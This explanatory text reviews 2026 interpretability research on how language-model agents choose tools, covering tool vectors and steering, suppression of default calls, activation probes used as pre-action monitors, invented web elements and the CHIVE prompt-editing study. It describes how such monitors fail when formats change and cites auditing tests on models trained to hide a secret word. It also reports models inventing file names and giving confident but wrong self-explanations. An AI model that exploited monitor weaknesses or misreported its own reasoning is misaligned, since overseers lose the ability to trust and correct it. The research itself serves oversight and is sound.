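The probes discussed so far mostly predicted whether a model would call a tool at all. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict which tool it will call. For each tool, they write two or three example requests, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for a weather tool. They run the model on each request and record its activations, a list of numbers, at the last token of the prompt. They then average the lists for each tool to get that tool's vector.

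To predict the tool for a new request, they record the activations h at the same place and look for the closest tool vector v. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

They steer the model from calling tool A to calling tool B by adding a multiple of the difference between the two vectors once, at the last token of the prompt.

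This example uses vectors of two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose the vector for reading a file is (3, 1), the vector for searching is (1, 3), and a new request produces (2.5, 1.5). The new vector's cosine similarity is 0.98 to reading and 0.76 to searching, so the method predicts a read. Subtracting the reading vector from the searching vector gives (−2, 2). Adding 0.7 times this difference to the new vector gives (1.1, 2.9), whose similarity is 0.63 to reading and almost 1 to searching. If the method works, the model now writes a search call.

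Wu and colleagues tested this on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The main test used 15 made-up tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target, and requests that had not gone into the vectors. They also tried longer lists and real tools:

| Test | Calls switched to the chosen tool |
|---|---|
| 15 made-up tools, eight models | 56–78% |
| The same requests without steering | 0–1% |
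| 150 tools, three models | 20–25% |
| Real airline service tools, eight models | 47–77% |
| Real tools from ToolBench, eight models | 23–37% |

The figures for real tools may be too high because the test requests were also used to compute the vectors. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs.

Many of the failures occur because the two tool names begin with the same token. A push at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes, so it can't switch a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`. In this setup, the method could succeed on at most 165 of the 210 pairs, and it succeeded on 161 to 163 of them in the three strongest models. With the ToolBench list, the push often moved the call to the right subject area, such as finance, but never from one tool to another within the same area. It also failed on near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`.

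### More than the next word

The prompt in the main test ended just where the model had to write the tool's name. The objection from Han and colleagues therefore applies, because the vector might capture only the next word. To check this, Wu and colleagues built a second vector that only raises the score of the target tool's name. It worked at least as well as the tool vectors at the last layer, but the tool vectors switched more calls in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely.

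They then removed from the steering vector every part that directly raises or lowers the score of a tool's name. At the best middle layers, 92–100% of the switches remained, but at the last layer at most two of the 210 pairs still switched. This is good evidence that part of the choice forms before the model turns it into a word.

Reading a tool from the activations is weaker evidence than steering, because a separate program that received only the text of the request identified the right tool about as well. But the activations also reflect the list of tools. When Wu and colleagues deleted the tool that a request needed, three models picked another listed tool in 35 cases. The last-layer activations pointed to the replacement in 22 of these cases after the deletion, compared with seven before it.

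The vectors can also help predict mistakes. Wrong calls were more common when a request was almost equally close to two tools. Across four models, the gap between the two highest similarities separated wrong from right calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. These figures are imprecise because each model made only 13 to 61 errors. Comparing the probabilities of the full tool names worked about as well and doesn't require activations, but it takes much more computing time. A near-tie suggests that the choice could easily have gone the other way, but it doesn't show what in the context made the two tools so close.

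It is unclear whether any of this helps an agent over a whole task. In 20 airline service tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the tool the model chose with the one closest to its activations whenever the two differed. The success rates of five models changed by −30 to +5 percentage points, and with so few tasks, none of the changes was statistically significant.

### Calling a tool by default

An agent sometimes answers without opening any file. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, explain such cases as the suppression of a default tendency to call tools. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of programming tasks that differed in one word. A request to "write" a function usually led to a tool call, while a request to "discuss" it led to a direct answer. They kept 500 pairs where the swap had this effect, using 300 to build a vector and 200 to test it.

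The vector is the average difference in activations between "write" and "discuss" requests, measured at layer 24 on the last token of the prompt. Adding it made the model call a tool on every "discuss" test prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write" test prompt. Selecting pairs with a clear contrast probably helped produce these results. In long customer-service conversations not used to build the vector, adding it turned 70.0% of direct answers into tool calls, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls.

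To find out where the tendency to call comes from, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the text that the harness puts around the request. They measured the average probability that the model's response begins with a tool call, both for neutral requests and for requests to analyse or discuss:

| Text supplied by the harness | Neutral request | Request to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool definitions and format template | 84.9% | 0.4% |
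| Without the format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Without the tool definitions | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The format template, which shows the model how to write a tool call, makes calling a tool the default. The tool definitions make the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. The default applies only when there is a task, since empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls.

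Gong and colleagues then broke the activity of four layers into 655,360 features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Features more active on "discuss" requests accounted for about twice as much of the difference between the two kinds of request as those more active on "write" requests. Switching off the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on "discuss" requests from zero to 25.5%, with the wording unchanged. Suppression also outweighed promotion in the other six models they tested, though by only 1.3 to 1 in one of them.

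So the harness's template and the verb in the developer's request may both affect whether a coding agent looks at the code before answering. For example, "discuss the rounding error" could lead it to answer from memory, while "fix the rounding error" could lead it to search. The study doesn't address which tool the model picks or what arguments it writes.

### A warning before the action

If an agent should have read a file and didn't, the log has no entry for the missing read. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, propose comparing what the task requires, what the model's activations indicate and what the agent does. Before each action, they average the activations over the last 32 tokens and pass them through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One probe uses these features to estimate whether the step needs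 a tool, and a second uses them to estimate whether the action's risk is low, medium or high.

If the activations indicate that a tool is needed but the agent is about to answer directly, the harness could pause the run and ask for a review. A log would reveal the problem only afterwards, and only to someone who knew that a call was missing. Tatsat and Shater make a qualitative judgement that logs have low value for audits and that their own method has high value. They also say that a probe on the raw activations predicts better than one on the features, which they chose because an auditor can inspect them.

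Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent runs and marked a step as needing a tool if the dataset's reference answer called one. The first probe therefore learns to predict whether an agent should call a tool at that step, which isn't necessarily what this model is about to do. They also switched off the features that mattered most to the probes and checked how the probes' predictions changed. As they point out, this tests the monitor, not the model's decision, because the model runs as before. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, switched features off inside the model and measured its tool calls.

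In the billing example, the monitor would probably give the same two readings for `totals.py` and `rounding.py`, because opening either file requires a tool and the risk labels put most read-only actions in the lowest class.

### Page elements that don't exist

A web agent has to name the button or field it wants to use, much as a coding agent names a file. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the agent names an element that isn't available. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites and gave it a list of the possible actions at each step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when looking for a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search field that wasn't listed.

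A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted such errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. The probe may partly be detecting features of the page, since a site without a search field makes this mistake more likely. Aghzal and colleagues therefore also tried steering, using a probe from the point where the model starts to name the element. Steering corrected up to 85% of the invented elements and turned 7% of the valid actions into invented ones. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invented elements would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

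But Aghzal and colleagues could not establish why the model invents elements. The best combination of changes to individual parts of the network corrected only 8.9% of the errors. The list of actions clearly influenced the choice, but they couldn't identify which property of the list mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its own history, so damaging the list often made no difference. The steering also lost much of its effect when they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. A harness update that changes how search results look could therefore make a working monitor unreliable.

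### From a tool's name to a file path

None of these studies tried to read or steer a coding agent's choice of file. An agent picks a tool from a short list in its context, but it writes a file path as an open-ended argument to a tool call. Researchers can write example requests for each of 15 tools, whereas a repository may contain thousands of files, and those files differ from project to project. The agent also opens some paths that have never appeared in its context.

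Wu and colleagues made one small attempt to steer a tool call's argument. Using Gemma 3 4B, they kept the tool fixed and tried to change the argument from Tokyo to Paris, but it stayed the same in all 30 trials. They intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so intervening at the point where the model writes the city might still work.

File paths such as `billing/totals.py` and `billing/rounding.py` also start with the same folder name, so a last-layer push on the first token of the path couldn't separate them, just as it couldn't separate `get_weather` from `get_news`. The files in a single search result may be an easier target, since that list is short and already in the context.

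### Testing whether the readings explain anything

A reading of the activations should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to test this on a large scale. It finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and looks for the cause by editing the prompt, in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
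2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour.
3. **Edit.** An investigating agent makes 10 to 15 changes to the prompt. After each one the model answers another 30 times, and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the system keeps only those with high scores.

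In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the results of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers explaining the function. After the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made the error in one of 30.

In another case, a model called a tool with a file name it had made up. The investigator traced this to a rule in the instructions to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Presumably the rule had kept it from saying so. This explains why the model invented a name, but not why it chose that particular one.

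A third case resembles a choice from search results. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, in all 30 answers. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity, but when the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. These thresholds reduce the influence of chance, but they exclude many effects that a developer might care about. In the invented billing example, moving `totals.py` to the end of the search results lowers its probability from 55% to 40%, a real 15-point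 effect that CHIVE would record as no change.

### Three tools that did not help

In the test, a predicting model is given the transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a short description of the activations at a chosen token. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Tatsat and Shater use, lists the most active features at that token, with their labels.

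On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the predictors achieved these AUROC values:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and when the predictor could make more calls or read more tokens.

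The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Its descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one example, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned and Gemma had copied from another tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Given only the transcript, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

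The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something and asked an auditor to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier in one respect. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, that word shows up in its activations but not in the prompt, so the auditor only has to notice the extra word. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The activations at `totals.py` would contain something about invoice totals whether or not the name led the agent to open the file.

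The predictors could read activations but not change them. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and steering would come close to doing the same. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to interventions such as those of Wu and colleagues. It also leaves open whether the activations lack the causal link or these tools fail to detect it.

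### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a certain edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions based on investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 based on its own investigations.

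The models then answered a kind of question that the training had not targeted. The prompt included a hint, such as the user's own opinion on a moral dispute, and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of cases where it hadn't. The larger model never answered yes before training, and training raised its detection rate to only 11%, though with no false alarms. On exam questions with planted hints, the rate rose from 19% to 45%.

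Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, where they did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. This doesn't mean they had learned to inspect themselves, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of one model's behaviour, the model predicting itself did no better than the other. A developer could therefore train a separate model to predict a coding agent's behaviour, given enough experiments.

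Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak models predict the effect of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident and often wrong about the effects. When asked to explain its verdicts on moral disputes, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed them to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of cases where it hadn't.

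### Getting at the activations

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run CHIVE's editing experiments, which cost one or two dollars per investigation. Tool vectors, probes and steering require the model's weights or the cooperation of the company that runs it. A developer can't avoid this requirement by preparing the vectors on an open model. When Wu and colleagues applied a vector from a Gemma model directly to a Qwen model, it didn't switch any calls from one tool to another.

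Someone also has to save the activations during the run or recompute them later. In Gemma 3 4B, one layer's activations at one token take up 10 kilobytes, so saving all 34 layers for one token per step takes about 340 kilobytes per step, or about 17 megabytes for a run of 50 steps. Saving them for every token in a 100,000-token context would take about 35 gigabytes. A developer who saves only the last token before each response can apply tool vectors later, but won't have the activations at the search result that listed `rounding.py`.

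Recomputing the activations requires the same weights and the exact text the model processed, including any hidden reasoning and compacted history. Small rounding differences would probably not affect a clear reading, but they could reverse a near-tie. If the provider has encrypted part of the text, only the provider can recompute the activations. Recomputing them is impossible if nobody has kept the old weights.
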